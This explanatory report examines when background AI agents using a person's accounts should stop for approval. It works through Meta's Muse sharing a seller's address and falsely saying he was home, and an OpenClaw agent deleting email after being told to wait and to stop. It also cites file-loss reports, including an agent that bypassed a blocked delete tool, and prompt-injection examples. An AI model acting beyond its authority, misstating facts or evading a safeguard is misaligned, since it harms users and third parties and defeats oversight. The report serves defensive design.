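# When AI agents working in the background with a person's accounts should stop and ask

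## Agents that work in the background with a person's accounts

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software. It can open a mailbox, move a calendar entry or fill in an order form, whereas a chatbot only writes an answer for the user to act on. A background agent works while its user is asleep or busy with something else. It uses the user's own accounts, so the email it sends goes out under the user's name.

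Such agents became mass products in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse on September 8, OpenAI launched Dots on September 29, and Anthropic announced Claude Duet in October. According to Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent within about six weeks, and about a quarter use it on any given day (Shao, 2026, *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*). These products need little prompting. Duet checks connected accounts every few hours, drafts replies, chases unpaid invoices, and messages the user when it has finished something or needs a decision. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work can start a task once, on a schedule, when an event occurs, or by watching for changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

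In a hypothetical example, a self-employed piano teacher tells her assistant at eleven at night to answer the parents who have written, sort out next week's lessons and reorder whatever the studio is short of. She then goes to bed and doesn't look at her phone until seven.

### What changes when the user is away

Some safeguards depend on the user watching the screen, which a sleeping user can't do for those eight hours. OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites, which requires the user to keep the tab active and pauses the agent when the user moves away. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares watching the agent on a bank's site to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. Mistakes can also stay hidden for much longer than a night. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) cites the security firm Manifold's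 public record of 59 incidents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59.

The assistant also has to wait for answers. If it asks a question at midnight, it gets the answer at seven, and this delay can be a reason to ask sooner. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. An agent that lacks a detail can search old records for it, ask the person, or get on with the parts of the task that don't depend on it. In the model, having more of this other work can make it better to ask early, because the answer may arrive while the agent is busy, and the agent can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. So if the assistant can't tell whether the teacher takes pupils on Saturdays, it should probably send her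 the question straight away and spend the night dealing with the other parents. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, but someone reading messages at seven in the morning may make mistakes.

The third change is that actions build on one another. Suppose a parent writes "can we do Thursday instead?" and means a Thursday next month. The assistant moves this week's lesson, offers the empty slot to a family on the waiting list, and shifts the teacher's dentist appointment to make room. By seven the other family has accepted, and the misreading has affected three arrangements, two of them involving people who did nothing wrong.

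In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and Gupta (2025) studied when an agent should pause for confirmation during a long task. They had 48 people monitor agents and repair their mistakes. Confirmations along the way cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single confirmation at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. But the participants were there to respond. If the user is asleep, an early pause can hold up every later step until morning.

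### What the accounts permit and what the user allowed

The assistant can act for the teacher because it holds her credentials, which prove to a service that a request comes from her. These may be her password, a browser session in which she has already logged in, or an access token. An access token is a digital key that a service issues in place of the password for limited use of an account, and the user can revoke it. The scope of a token or permission states which data it covers, which actions it allows, and how long it lasts. Unlike a password, which gives access to the whole account, a token can give access to the calendar but not the mail, though how finely access can be divided depends on the service.

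The teacher's delegated authority is what she has actually allowed the assistant to do, which may be much less than the credentials make possible. An action outside that authority is an out-of-authorization action, even if it does no harm. Vogel, who heads the AI governance organization EqualAI, gives two examples involving an assistant called Instinct. It sent an innocuous email for the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton without consulting her. When another investor, Jason Yeh, asked it to find open dinner reservations, it booked a table, and Yeh was left with a $200 cancellation fee. In both cases the assistant was technically able to act but did not have permission. Vogel argues that permission to read an inbox should not automatically become permission to send from it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) attributes part of the problem to reduced oversight, which leaves agents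 more room to misread what users intend.

Outsiders can exploit the same gap through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. In an OpenAI example similar to the piano teacher's case, a user asks an agent to respond to the overnight email, one message comes from an attacker, and the agent finds the user's bank statements and shares them. The attacker doesn't need a password because the agent already has access to the account. OpenAI advises users to give an agent only the data and credentials that the task needs, and to give specific instructions, since broad ones make it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. The instruction "Answer the parents" is fairly broad. A mail assistant also needs to see and do a lot, and Anthropic writes in its help page for Claude Cowork that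 the impact of a failure depends almost entirely on what Claude can see and what it may do.

### Eight kinds of operation

Anthropic's page sorts an agent's tools into read tools and write tools. That division is too coarse for deciding when to ask, because saving an unsent draft and paying a $500 deposit are both writes. The eight kinds of action below cover most of what an overnight assistant might do.

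| Operation | In the piano teacher's night | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Opens the parents' emails | Nothing, unless the content travels on |
| Drafting | Writes a reply and leaves it unsent | Deleting the draft |
| Sending or posting | Answers a parent; posts a notice on the studio's page | A correction, after people have read it |
| Deleting | Clears out old newsletters | A trash folder or a backup, if one exists |
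| Running commands | Runs a script that renames sheet-music files | Depends on the command |
| Spending | Orders music stands; pays a deposit | A refund, if the seller grants one |
| Disclosing personal data | Gives a stranger her home address | Nothing can undo it |
| Widening its own access | Connects her bank account to itself | Revoking the access; earlier actions stand |

The list is close to the one in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which is based on 538 software tools. Yan records separately how sensitive the data is and whether an action reaches beyond the user's own environment, so reading a bank record still counts as reading, even though the information is sensitive. For financial firms, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses twelve classes, from reading to creating further agents and granting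 them credentials. The last class is labeled "amplifying" because its effect goes beyond a single action. Widening access has its own row in the table for the same reason. When CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance with five partner agencies (CISA, 2026), it named privilege escalation (gaining more access than intended) among the new risks of agents.

Disclosure can be hard to spot because it can happen during other operations, even reading. When an agent fetches a web page, it sends out the address it wants, and that address can contain private data. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested different approval rules on 2,158 recorded agent runs. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. A simple rule based on reading versus writing would have made the agent ask before 18 of those actions. A rule that also treated web visits as possible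 leaks once the agent had read some data would have made it ask before all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, this second rule raised the number of approval requests from 1,895 to 1,904. That is a small increase, but the logs come from a single older model, and a user who is asked may still approve a harmful action.

### Four properties that set them apart

Whether the agent should wait depends on how reversible the action is, how much it affects other people, how much the user could lose, and how uncertain the agent is about what the user wants. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar list and adds novelty, since an action the agent has never taken in this setting deserves more scrutiny than a routine one.

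Reversibility is the hardest of these to pin down. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes:

- R0: the action changes nothing.
- R1: the user's side can restore the earlier state exactly.
- R2: a further step can make up for the action at a known, limited cost.
- R3: recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort.
- R4: nothing can recall the action or compensate for it.

An earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, the user or agent already has the power to write it back, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Deliberate disclosure belongs in R4 because it fails the last condition, since deleting a message doesn't make its reader forget it.

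Time away from the screen makes an agent's changes harder to undo, even when a backup exists. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added someone else's edit, and then undid the agent's change. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later edit every time. A more careful merge kept the later edit when the two were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. If the assistant changes the recital program at two and a colleague corrects it at six, the teacher's "undo" at seven may erase the correction too.

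Whether an action is reversible also depends on the setting. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in their Chromium and Firefox setups but not in Safari. People disagree about reversibility ratings, too. A coauthor who reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, matched the draft classification for only 75. Yan's three annotators, however, agreed closely on what type of action each tool performs (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The two exercises differ too much for a strict comparison, but they suggest that the type of action is a better starting point for a permission rule than a fixed "reversible" label.

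Irreversible actions may be rare for agents overall but common for an assistant that answers mail. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes Anthropic research in which only a tiny fraction of agent actions had irreversible consequences, such as messages to outsiders, but software engineering dominated that sample. A mail assistant sends such messages all night, and each one can lead somebody else to change their plans.

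### When asking is worth the interruption

A check-in is a pause in which the agent waits for the user's decision, and an approval request is the message in which the agent asks for that decision. The agent can avoid the pause if the user gives a standing permission, which is one approval that covers future actions of the same kind, or if an automatic reviewer, a separate AI model, allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Each of these arrangements requires deciding which actions are worth a person's attention.

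The classic treatment is Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. It describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar with a proposed appointment without asking. Horvitz's principle is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

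An agent that can only act or do nothing should act when the probability that the user wants the action exceeds H / (H + G), where G is the gain from a wanted action and H is the harm from an unwanted one, both compared with doing nothing. If the harm is nine times the gain, the threshold is 90%. Asking usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but is worth less than doing a wanted action immediately. Adding it as an option therefore produces two thresholds. The agent does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

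A simpler version is enough for an agent that is about to do something and could ask first. Let p be the chance that the action is not what the user wants, and L the loss if it goes ahead anyway. Acting without asking costs p × L on average. Asking costs c, for the interruption and the delay. It also doesn't remove the whole risk, because the user may approve a bad action without noticing the problem. If d is the chance that the user notices, an expected loss of p × (1 − d) × L remains. Asking therefore pays when

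p × d × L > c

Horvitz has no separate term for a user who overlooks the mistake, so d is an addition.

Suppose a recital hall emails to ask for a $500 non-refundable deposit. There is a 1% chance that the teacher doesn't want the booking and an 80% chance that she would notice the problem if asked, and asking costs 50 cents. Asking prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × $500 = $4, so the assistant should ask. Now suppose the assistant is about to archive an email, with a 2% chance of being wrong and a loss of $1 if it is. Asking would save 0.02 × 0.8 × $1, which is under two cents, so the assistant should archive the email without asking. These numbers are made up, but the conclusions would hold even if the numbers were quite inaccurate. With the other figures unchanged, asking is worthwhile for the deposit whenever the chance of being wrong exceeds one in 800, and for the email only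 when it exceeds 62.5%.

Reversibility affects L, since an easy undo limits the loss to the trouble of undoing. Under the rule, though, an irreversible action doesn't always need approval. Nobody can unsend "see you Tuesday at four", but if the message has a 1% chance of being wrong and a mistake costs $5 to put right, asking saves only four cents. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* holds that irreversible actions, including sending email, always warrant approval. Under that policy, the teacher would wake up to an approval request for every reply.

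At night, c depends on how the assistant asks. Wang and colleagues separate the cost of notifying the person, the cost of answering and the cost of waiting. If waking the teacher at two costs her $20 worth of sleep, the $4 benefit doesn't justify it. A silent message that she finds at seven might still cost only the 50 cents, if the hall will hold the date. The assistant could also search her old mail for hints about the booking, which lowers p without bothering her but means reading more of her correspondence. The utility formula in *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) counts this kind of privacy loss alongside interruptions, questions and errors.

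The other two inputs, d and p, are unreliable. The 80% for d is an assumption, and measured rates at which people notice dangerous requests vary with the design. In one arm of Yan's experiment, participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 actions that went beyond the task and still ran. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many requests, can lower d further, so an unnecessary question about archiving also makes the later question about the deposit less useful. Prompt injection can distort the agent's estimate of p. An agent misled by a hidden instruction may be quite confident that its user wants the bank statements sent, and a rule that relies on its estimate will then fail when a question is most needed.

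*Proactive Service Agents* treats authorization as a condition that no benefit can outweigh. An agent that doesn't know whether it has permission may ask for it but may not act. On that view, comparing p × d × L with c only decides which of the permitted actions deserve a check-in. Suppose the hall will release the date at midnight and losing it would cost the teacher $300. The cost of waiting now far exceeds the $4 benefit, so by the formula alone the assistant should pay at once. But she asked for studio supplies and never mentioned deposits, so under this rule the assistant has to leave the deposit unpaid until she answers.

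## Answering messages and arranging a sale: Meta's Muse and the shared home address

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Robb had given Muse one permission to answer messages, and with it Muse accepted a low offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address, and told the buyer that Robb was home when he was out. Meta investigated and found that its privacy controls had not failed.

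### How Meta designed Muse

Muse runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer in Meta's cloud) dedicated to one user. Meta's launch statement, *Introducing Muse*, describes the machine as having its own browser, holding both the agent and the user's data, and being inaccessible to other users' agents. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) also reports the dedicated machine. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and it can fill in forms and negotiate. It comes back to the user when something changes or when it needs approval.

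The machine keeps passwords and other credentials in secure storage. Muse can use them without seeing them, even when the user types a password into the agent's browser. This is a sensible protection against prompt injection, since hidden text on a web page can't make a model repeat a password it has never read. But it doesn't limit what Muse can do once logged in.

Muse's actions reach the internet only if a separate agent called Sentinel approves them. Sentinel asks the user for permission "when needed", so an outgoing action can go through, stop, or wait for the user. Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, but Meta isolates it from Muse at the system level.

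Meta lets users choose which apps Muse connects to and how much access it gets. For example, they can let it read email but not send it. They can disconnect a service at any time and view a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do. Meta also says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

It's unclear how these last two controls fit together, because the launch statement doesn't say whether Muse still checks before each email once a user has switched on sending. It refers readers to a longer paper, Sheasha (2026), *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, for more detail. In Robb's case, the setting he had chosen once replaced any later check.

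### The keyboard sale

Robb was selling an MX Keys Mini keyboard. He gave his building's address as the pickup location and asked Muse to handle inquiries. For Marketplace messages he chose "Allow Always", so Muse could reply without asking for approval each time, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*.

A buyer made an offer that Robb later called a "lowball price". Muse accepted it and agreed to a pickup, and when the buyer asked for the address, Muse sent it. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, gives the times for the rest of the evening:

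- Around 9:15 p.m. the buyer reached the building. He messaged several times, and nobody came down.
- At 9:27 Muse replied, "Yep I'm here!"
- At 9:38 the buyer left. He gave Robb a negative rating.

Muse then apologized to the buyer in Robb's name and proposed another date for the pickup. Robb learned of all this only late that night and told Muse to ask him before agreeing to any future pickup.

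These times come from Muse's summary, which Robb published as a screenshot. An agent's account of its own mistake isn't the best evidence, but the Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and reported a wait of about 20 minutes, which fits. Robb makes his living from technology content and told the Associated Press he went into the sale "like a guinea pig", so he had something to gain from a good story. But his argument with Meta was about permission, and Meta doesn't seem to have disputed that Muse sent the messages.

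### What Robb and Meta say about permission

David Singleton, an executive on the Muse team, responded on X while Meta was still looking into the case. He wrote that his team's past investigations of similar reports had consistently found that Muse "was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb answered that Muse had not asked him about this sale until the buyer had already turned up.

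The two accounts later became more consistent. Robb went through the activity with Meta and learned that his standing permission covered a reply template containing the address. Grantham-Philips (2026) reports in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that Robb now traces the disclosure to the "always allow" permission. He had thought that, even with that permission, Muse would check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. Singleton said that Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls".

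The remaining dispute is whether permission to reply includes permission to arrange a visit. Meta's side has some merit, because Robb typed his address into a place meant for telling buyers where to come, asked an agent to deal with those buyers, and turned off the approval requests. A buyer collecting a keyboard also has to learn the address at some point.

But people usually give out a home address late in a sale, to one buyer, after agreeing on a time when they will be home. Entering a pickup location doesn't mean that any buyer may have it on any evening. Arntz (2026), writing for the security company Malwarebytes in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, similarly objects that a user who lets an agent answer messages may find that it has also given out private details or promised an in-person meeting.

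If the similar reports Singleton mentioned were complaints about things users had technically permitted, the approval requests may not have made clear what people were agreeing to, or the users may not have read them carefully. In either case, a record that someone pressed "allow" is weak evidence that they wanted what followed.

Muse made a different kind of mistake with another item Robb was selling, seemingly suggesting that he would take $100 less than his minimum. Robb had given a clear instruction in this case, and Meta acknowledged the error when the Associated Press asked about it. A better model might fix this sort of problem. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers newer Meta models that help agents remember details and work through complex tasks. But better memory wouldn't have kept the address private, because the permission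 already allowed Muse to send it.

### What "Allow Always" left open

"Allow Always" gave the agent permission to send Marketplace messages indefinitely, but didn't specify who could receive them, what private information they could contain, or what the agent could promise in them.

Those gaps matter because sending a message is a single operation for the software but can do many different things. With the same tool, Muse:

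- accepted a price;
- disclosed a home address;
- invited a stranger to the building;
- made a false statement about where Robb was;
- apologized for him and proposed another visit.

Some of these are much easier to fix than others. Robb could have gone back to the buyer about the price, though it would have caused some annoyance. Only the buyer or Facebook could remove the bad rating. Nobody can make the buyer forget the address, which puts the disclosure in R4, the last of Waghmare and Sufi's classes. A reply saying that the keyboard is still for sale, by contrast, would do little or no harm.

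An agent can also commit its user to something without spending the user's money. Meta's examples of sensitive actions include making a purchase, so Muse should ask Robb before buying a keyboard for him. Yet it agreed, without asking, to sell his keyboard at a price he disliked. The sale fell through, so a court will probably never have to decide whether that price bound Robb, but the buyer made a trip in reliance on it. The $200 dinner cancellation fee that Vogel describes also came about because an assistant made a promise and its user had to deal with the consequences.

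Sentinel doesn't appear to have helped, although every one of these messages passed through it if it worked as Meta describes. Isolating a reviewer from the agent is useful when an attacker has taken control of the agent, but nobody attacked Muse. The buyer made an ordinary request for an address, and Sentinel presumably didn't ask Robb for approval because he had already given standing permission. Hiding the passwords didn't help either, since Muse was using the account in a way Robb had authorized.

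### Why sellers want a standing permission

An agent that asked the seller about every message would be nearly useless for this job. Ammon News' *Facebook Marketplace’s new AI ends the “is this available” nightmare* describes sellers who get a stream of messages within minutes of posting an item, many from people asking whether it is still available or whether the seller would take $20. To deal with these messages, Meta introduced automatic replies that use the price, description and pickup location from the listing.

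A prepared reply is fine for facts that are suitable for every buyer, such as the keyboard's condition. Whether to give a particular buyer the seller's address tonight depends on who is asking, what they have agreed to and whether the seller will be home, even though the address itself doesn't change.

The recipient can matter as much as the content. The piano teacher's assistant discloses nothing new when it tells a current pupil's parent "same place as last week", but if it sends the teacher's address to someone who found the studio online an hour ago, it tells a stranger the home address of a woman who may live alone. Arntz advises users to check exactly who can receive what an agent writes, since "anyone who messages me" is a much larger group than "people I approve".

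### The buyer's side

The buyer hadn't installed Muse or agreed to any of its settings. The messages came from Robb's account and were written as if Robb were typing, so the buyer had good reason to think a person was answering. He had already been outside for about 12 minutes when he read "Yep I'm here!", and he stayed for another 11. Robb told the Associated Press it was "almost like teasing the guy". The two eventually made amends.

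A calculation that counts only the user's losses leaves out the buyer's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failed pickup means a $30 loss for the seller, from the trouble and a bad rating, and a $20 loss for the buyer, from wasted time and travel. An agent that considers only the seller will count a loss of $30 instead of $50. In Robb's case, asking was worthwhile at either figure. The difference could matter for actions that are convenient for the user and mostly inconvenient for other people, such as repeatedly moving appointments.

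Telling the buyer that he was dealing with an agent would have helped somewhat. Before setting out, he could have asked Robb to confirm, and he might have trusted the message "I'm here" less. But a dishonest buyer who knows that software is answering can try to manipulate it, for example by claiming that the seller has already agreed to a lower price. Disclosure also wouldn't have protected Robb's address.

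A true answer about Robb's whereabouts could have been more dangerous than the false one, which wasted someone's evening. An agent that can read its user's calendar could accurately tell a stranger that the seller is away until Sunday. If the stranger already has the address, he now knows when the home will be empty. So an agent shouldn't reveal its user's whereabouts just because the information is correct.

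### Where a check-in would have fallen

If the rule for when to ask depends on what a message does, Muse can send most replies without asking and check with the user only before the few that matter. Basing the rule on the tool would mean asking before every Marketplace message or before none, and both are poor choices. The table applies a rule based on what each message does to the sale. Its first row is a typical inquiry, and the others follow what Muse did.

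| Message | Effect | Check-in |
|---|---|---|
| Says the keyboard is still available | Repeats the listing | None |
| Accepts a lower offer | Commits Robb to a price | Ask, unless the offer meets a minimum he has set |
| Agrees to a pickup | Brings a stranger to the building and requires Robb to be there | Ask before agreeing |
| Gives the address | Discloses it permanently | Ask, in the same request as the pickup |
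| "Yep I'm here!" | States where Robb is | Ask urgently, and don't guess |
| Apologizes and offers another day | Speaks for Robb about a mistake and proposes a new visit | Tell Robb what happened, then ask |

Muse could have asked Robb, in a single request, whether to accept the buyer's price, arrange for the keyboard to be collected at his building at about 9:15 that night, and share the address. He would probably have spotted the problem immediately, because he knew he was going to be out.

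This is a good kind of question to ask. People miss mistakes in approval requests when they have to work out what a command does or read a long list of details, but they generally know where they will be this evening. The rule that asking is worthwhile when p × d × L > c also favors it. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the time doesn't suit Robb (p), a 95% chance that he would notice (d), and a loss of $30 to him alone (L). Asking then saves 0.25 × 0.95 × $30, or about $7, while the interruption might cost 50 cents (c). These numbers are made up, but with the others unchanged, p could fall to about 2% before asking stopped being worthwhile.

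If Robb hadn't answered, Muse could have told the buyer that it would confirm the time later, which would have committed nobody to anything. The worst likely result would have been losing the buyer, a small loss for a second-hand keyboard.

Muse had much less time once the buyer was outside. It sent its false reply 12 minutes after he arrived, and he left 23 minutes after arriving. A silent notification might not have reached Robb in time, so a phone call or a loud alert would have been reasonable. Until Robb responded, Muse could honestly tell the buyer only that it didn't know whether Robb was in.

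### How software could recognize these messages

Some of the checks in the table are easy to build. Ordinary code can block any offer below a minimum price, without relying on a language model to follow the instruction. Such a check might have prevented the $100 mistake. Code can also search an outgoing message for the user's street address, although it will miss descriptions of the location, such as "the brick building opposite the pharmacy".

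Promises and invitations are harder to detect because their meaning often depends on earlier messages. If a buyer writes "can I come at nine?", the reply "sure" makes an appointment. The reply "Yep I'm here!" to a man standing outside and asking whether anyone is home contains no price, address or date, so a filter that looks for sensitive words would let it through. In another conversation the same words might only mean that the seller is online, so a reviewer has to read the whole exchange to understand them.

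A model that reads whole conversations will miss some commitments and will sometimes stop a harmless reply. If it stops harmless replies often, the seller will start approving requests without reading them or choose "Allow Always" again. A cautious design could therefore use code to check the minimum price and the exact address, and a reviewing model to check appointments and statements about the user.

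Robb's instruction never to agree to a pickup without asking describes an effect, and it's the right rule for his case. But if Muse only remembers the rule as an instruction, it may be no more reliable than the minimum price was. It would be better to enforce the rule in Sentinel, which already examines everything that leaves the machine and can send a request to the user.

### What changed afterwards

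Meta intends to make the Marketplace permission request clearer, according to Robb. That should help sellers who, like him, expect to be asked again before a visit. It won't help much if sellers must still either approve each reply individually or approve all replies in advance. A seller who understands that "always" includes the address may still want the agent to answer routine questions alone and ask about the rest.

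Robb largely disconnected Muse from his apps. He said it could have gone far worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable. He would still consider using Muse again, and has been trying a competing agent in the meantime.

Sellers can reduce the risk without waiting for a new design. Arntz suggests leaving automatic sending off if they only want help writing replies, and using a public meeting place if they want an agent to manage the listing. If the pickup location is a café, the prepared reply reveals nothing private, and a standing permission to send it is much safer. The agent would still need to ask whether the seller can be there, so that the buyer isn't left waiting.

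## Deleting and overwriting: an inbox clean-up and 290 reports of mishandled files

Unlike Matt Robb's agent, which acted on a permission he had given it, Summer Yue's agent acted after she had told it to wait. In February 2026, it started clearing out her email, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. Yue is a director of alignment at Meta, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps.

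### The inbox clean-up

For weeks Yue had tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox without trouble. She then asked it to look at her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts on his weblog and describes her screenshot of the chat. The agent ran one command after another on her mail, including a "nuclear option" for trashing everything from before February 15 that it hadn't already decided to keep. Meanwhile Yue was typing:

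- 6:00 p.m.: a question about what it was doing
- 6:01: "Do not do that"
- 6:02: "Stop don't do anything"
- 6:03: "STOP OPENCLAW"

None of this worked. She ran to the Mac mini on which the agent was running and shut down all its processes.

Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that Yue had lost her entire inbox. The researcher Kate Crawford repeated the claim on the main stage of a Barcelona technology fair, according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. The damage was probably smaller. In a message quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent told Yue that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds" of emails. Archiving doesn't delete emails, and Gmail, which the agent's commands targeted, normally keeps trashed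 messages for 30 days. Yue may have recovered most of her mail, but her instruction to wait did not protect it.

### Why the instruction disappeared

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's window holds the user's instructions, the commands the agent has run and everything it has read, so a large inbox fills the window quickly. OpenClaw then replaces the older part of the conversation with a short summary, which is called compaction. According to Yue, her inbox triggered compaction and the summary left out her instruction.

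The rest of the conversation may have made things worse. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail in other accounts when Yue asked it to check this one too. A summary of that session would mostly describe an agent clearing out mailboxes with its user's approval, so without the instruction to wait, the obvious next step was to clear out another. The toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so it couldn't have revealed the problem.

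Some evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. When Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question had just restated the instruction, so the answer doesn't show that the agent still had the instruction while it was deleting emails. Yue wasn't certain of the cause either. She had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's settings files, and wrote that she might have missed one, as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

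OpenClaw users can put lasting rules in a file that the agent reloads after compaction, and Yue's agent saved her rule in one after the deletions. Reloading the file keeps the agent from forgetting a rule, but the model can still ignore it. As an OpenClaw maintainer says in VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, "Prompts aren't enforcement." If Yue's mail software had let the agent label messages but not trash them, the agent could only have suggested deletions, even after forgetting her rule.

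### Stopping an agent from a distance

Yue's messages probably failed because OpenClaw recognized only a few exact stop commands. *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made around the time of the incident, shows that the program had previously recognized "/stop" and six single words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The word had to be the whole message, so "stop" would have worked but Yue's "STOP OPENCLAW" would not. Yue hasn't confirmed this explanation, but the change added two of her messages to the list word for word, and the release notes from OpenClaw (2026) add the third, "do not do that".

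OpenClaw treats any other message as ordinary chat. Under the current default, described in OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the model receives a new message only after the current batch of commands has finished. If one of those commands loops through the whole inbox, the model receives a request to stop only after the loop has ended, and may still not follow it.

A longer list of stop phrases helps, but people in a panic will still use phrases that aren't on it. The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* no longer includes "wait", which worked in February. The same page tells users to ask the agent to end any background processes it has started, which doesn't help much if the agent has stopped following instructions.

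A stop control on a phone should be a button or a fixed command that ordinary software carries out without going through the model. It has to end all running commands, including background ones, and cancel any queued ones. It should then confirm that everything has stopped. The user also needs a second way to stop the agent in case the computer doesn't respond. If the agent uses an access token, the user can cut off its access by revoking the token in the mail provider's settings. Few people could find that setting in a hurry, so the agent's app should link to it.

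Yue was at least watching. If the piano teacher's assistant did the same thing at two in the morning, she wouldn't find out until seven, too late for a stop button to help. A limit built into the mail software would help more. It could block the assistant from removing more than, say, 20 messages until she has looked at them.

### What 290 reports have in common

Yue's case is one of many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's vulnerability database. They cover 13 products, and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex had the most reports. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user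 had asked for the destruction. They labeled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that hadn't yet caused harm. A report can have several causes, so the counts below overlap.

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model took a wrong action | 130 | Told to delete only the files it had created, an agent deleted all the project's code |
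| The model didn't follow an instruction | 56 | An agent lost the instruction when a long session was compacted |
| Prompt injection | 21 | Hidden text on a web page led an agent to leak secrets |
| A technical safeguard failed | 147 | Blocked from deleting with its file tool, an agent deleted with a typed command |
| Fixed rules were too loose or too strict | 130 | A user turned off delete protection to remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project |
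| The user's review failed | 105 | A user approved a routine-looking command that ran harmful code |

In 28 of the 56 reports in the second row, the model lost an instruction to compaction, so what happened to Yue is a known fault. In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction.

In 80 of the 105 reports in the last row, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often through what programmers call "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). In 31, the user got an approval request that showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so six reports must belong to both groups. The 80 are little evidence of whether people can spot a bad action, because nobody was asked. They do show that people switch requests off, which the researchers attribute to having to answer hundreds in a session. The 31 are better evidence that a badly designed request is nearly useless, since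 a person who sees "python3 setup.py" can't tell what the script will delete.

These reports don't measure how often agents destroy files, or how often asking prevents it. People don't file a report when an approval request works, and someone who has lost a home directory is more likely to complain than someone who restored a file in ten seconds. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% ended in total or partial permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. Overwriting made up 44% of the harmful operations, deleting 39%, and leaking secrets 17%.

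### A filesystem that holds changes back

The researchers' remedy is YoloFS, a Linux filesystem (the software that stores and retrieves files) that sits between the agent and the disk.

First, YoloFS stages changes by storing the agent's edits separately and leaving the real files alone until the user accepts them. The agent sees its own edits and works normally, but it can't accept them itself. Second, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. Third, it asks the user before the agent reads or changes files in sensitive places, because a snapshot can't undo reading a password. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses the request and the agent moves on, which is a sensible default when the user may be asleep.

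Suppose the piano teacher's assistant runs its script to rename her sheet music and gives two pieces the same name. On an ordinary disk, the second file overwrites the first, which is lost. With staging, both originals are still there in the morning, and she finds a list showing that one file would disappear.

For the first test, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, for example, a code checker deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it saw the changes but accepted them as normal, including one in which a script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original.

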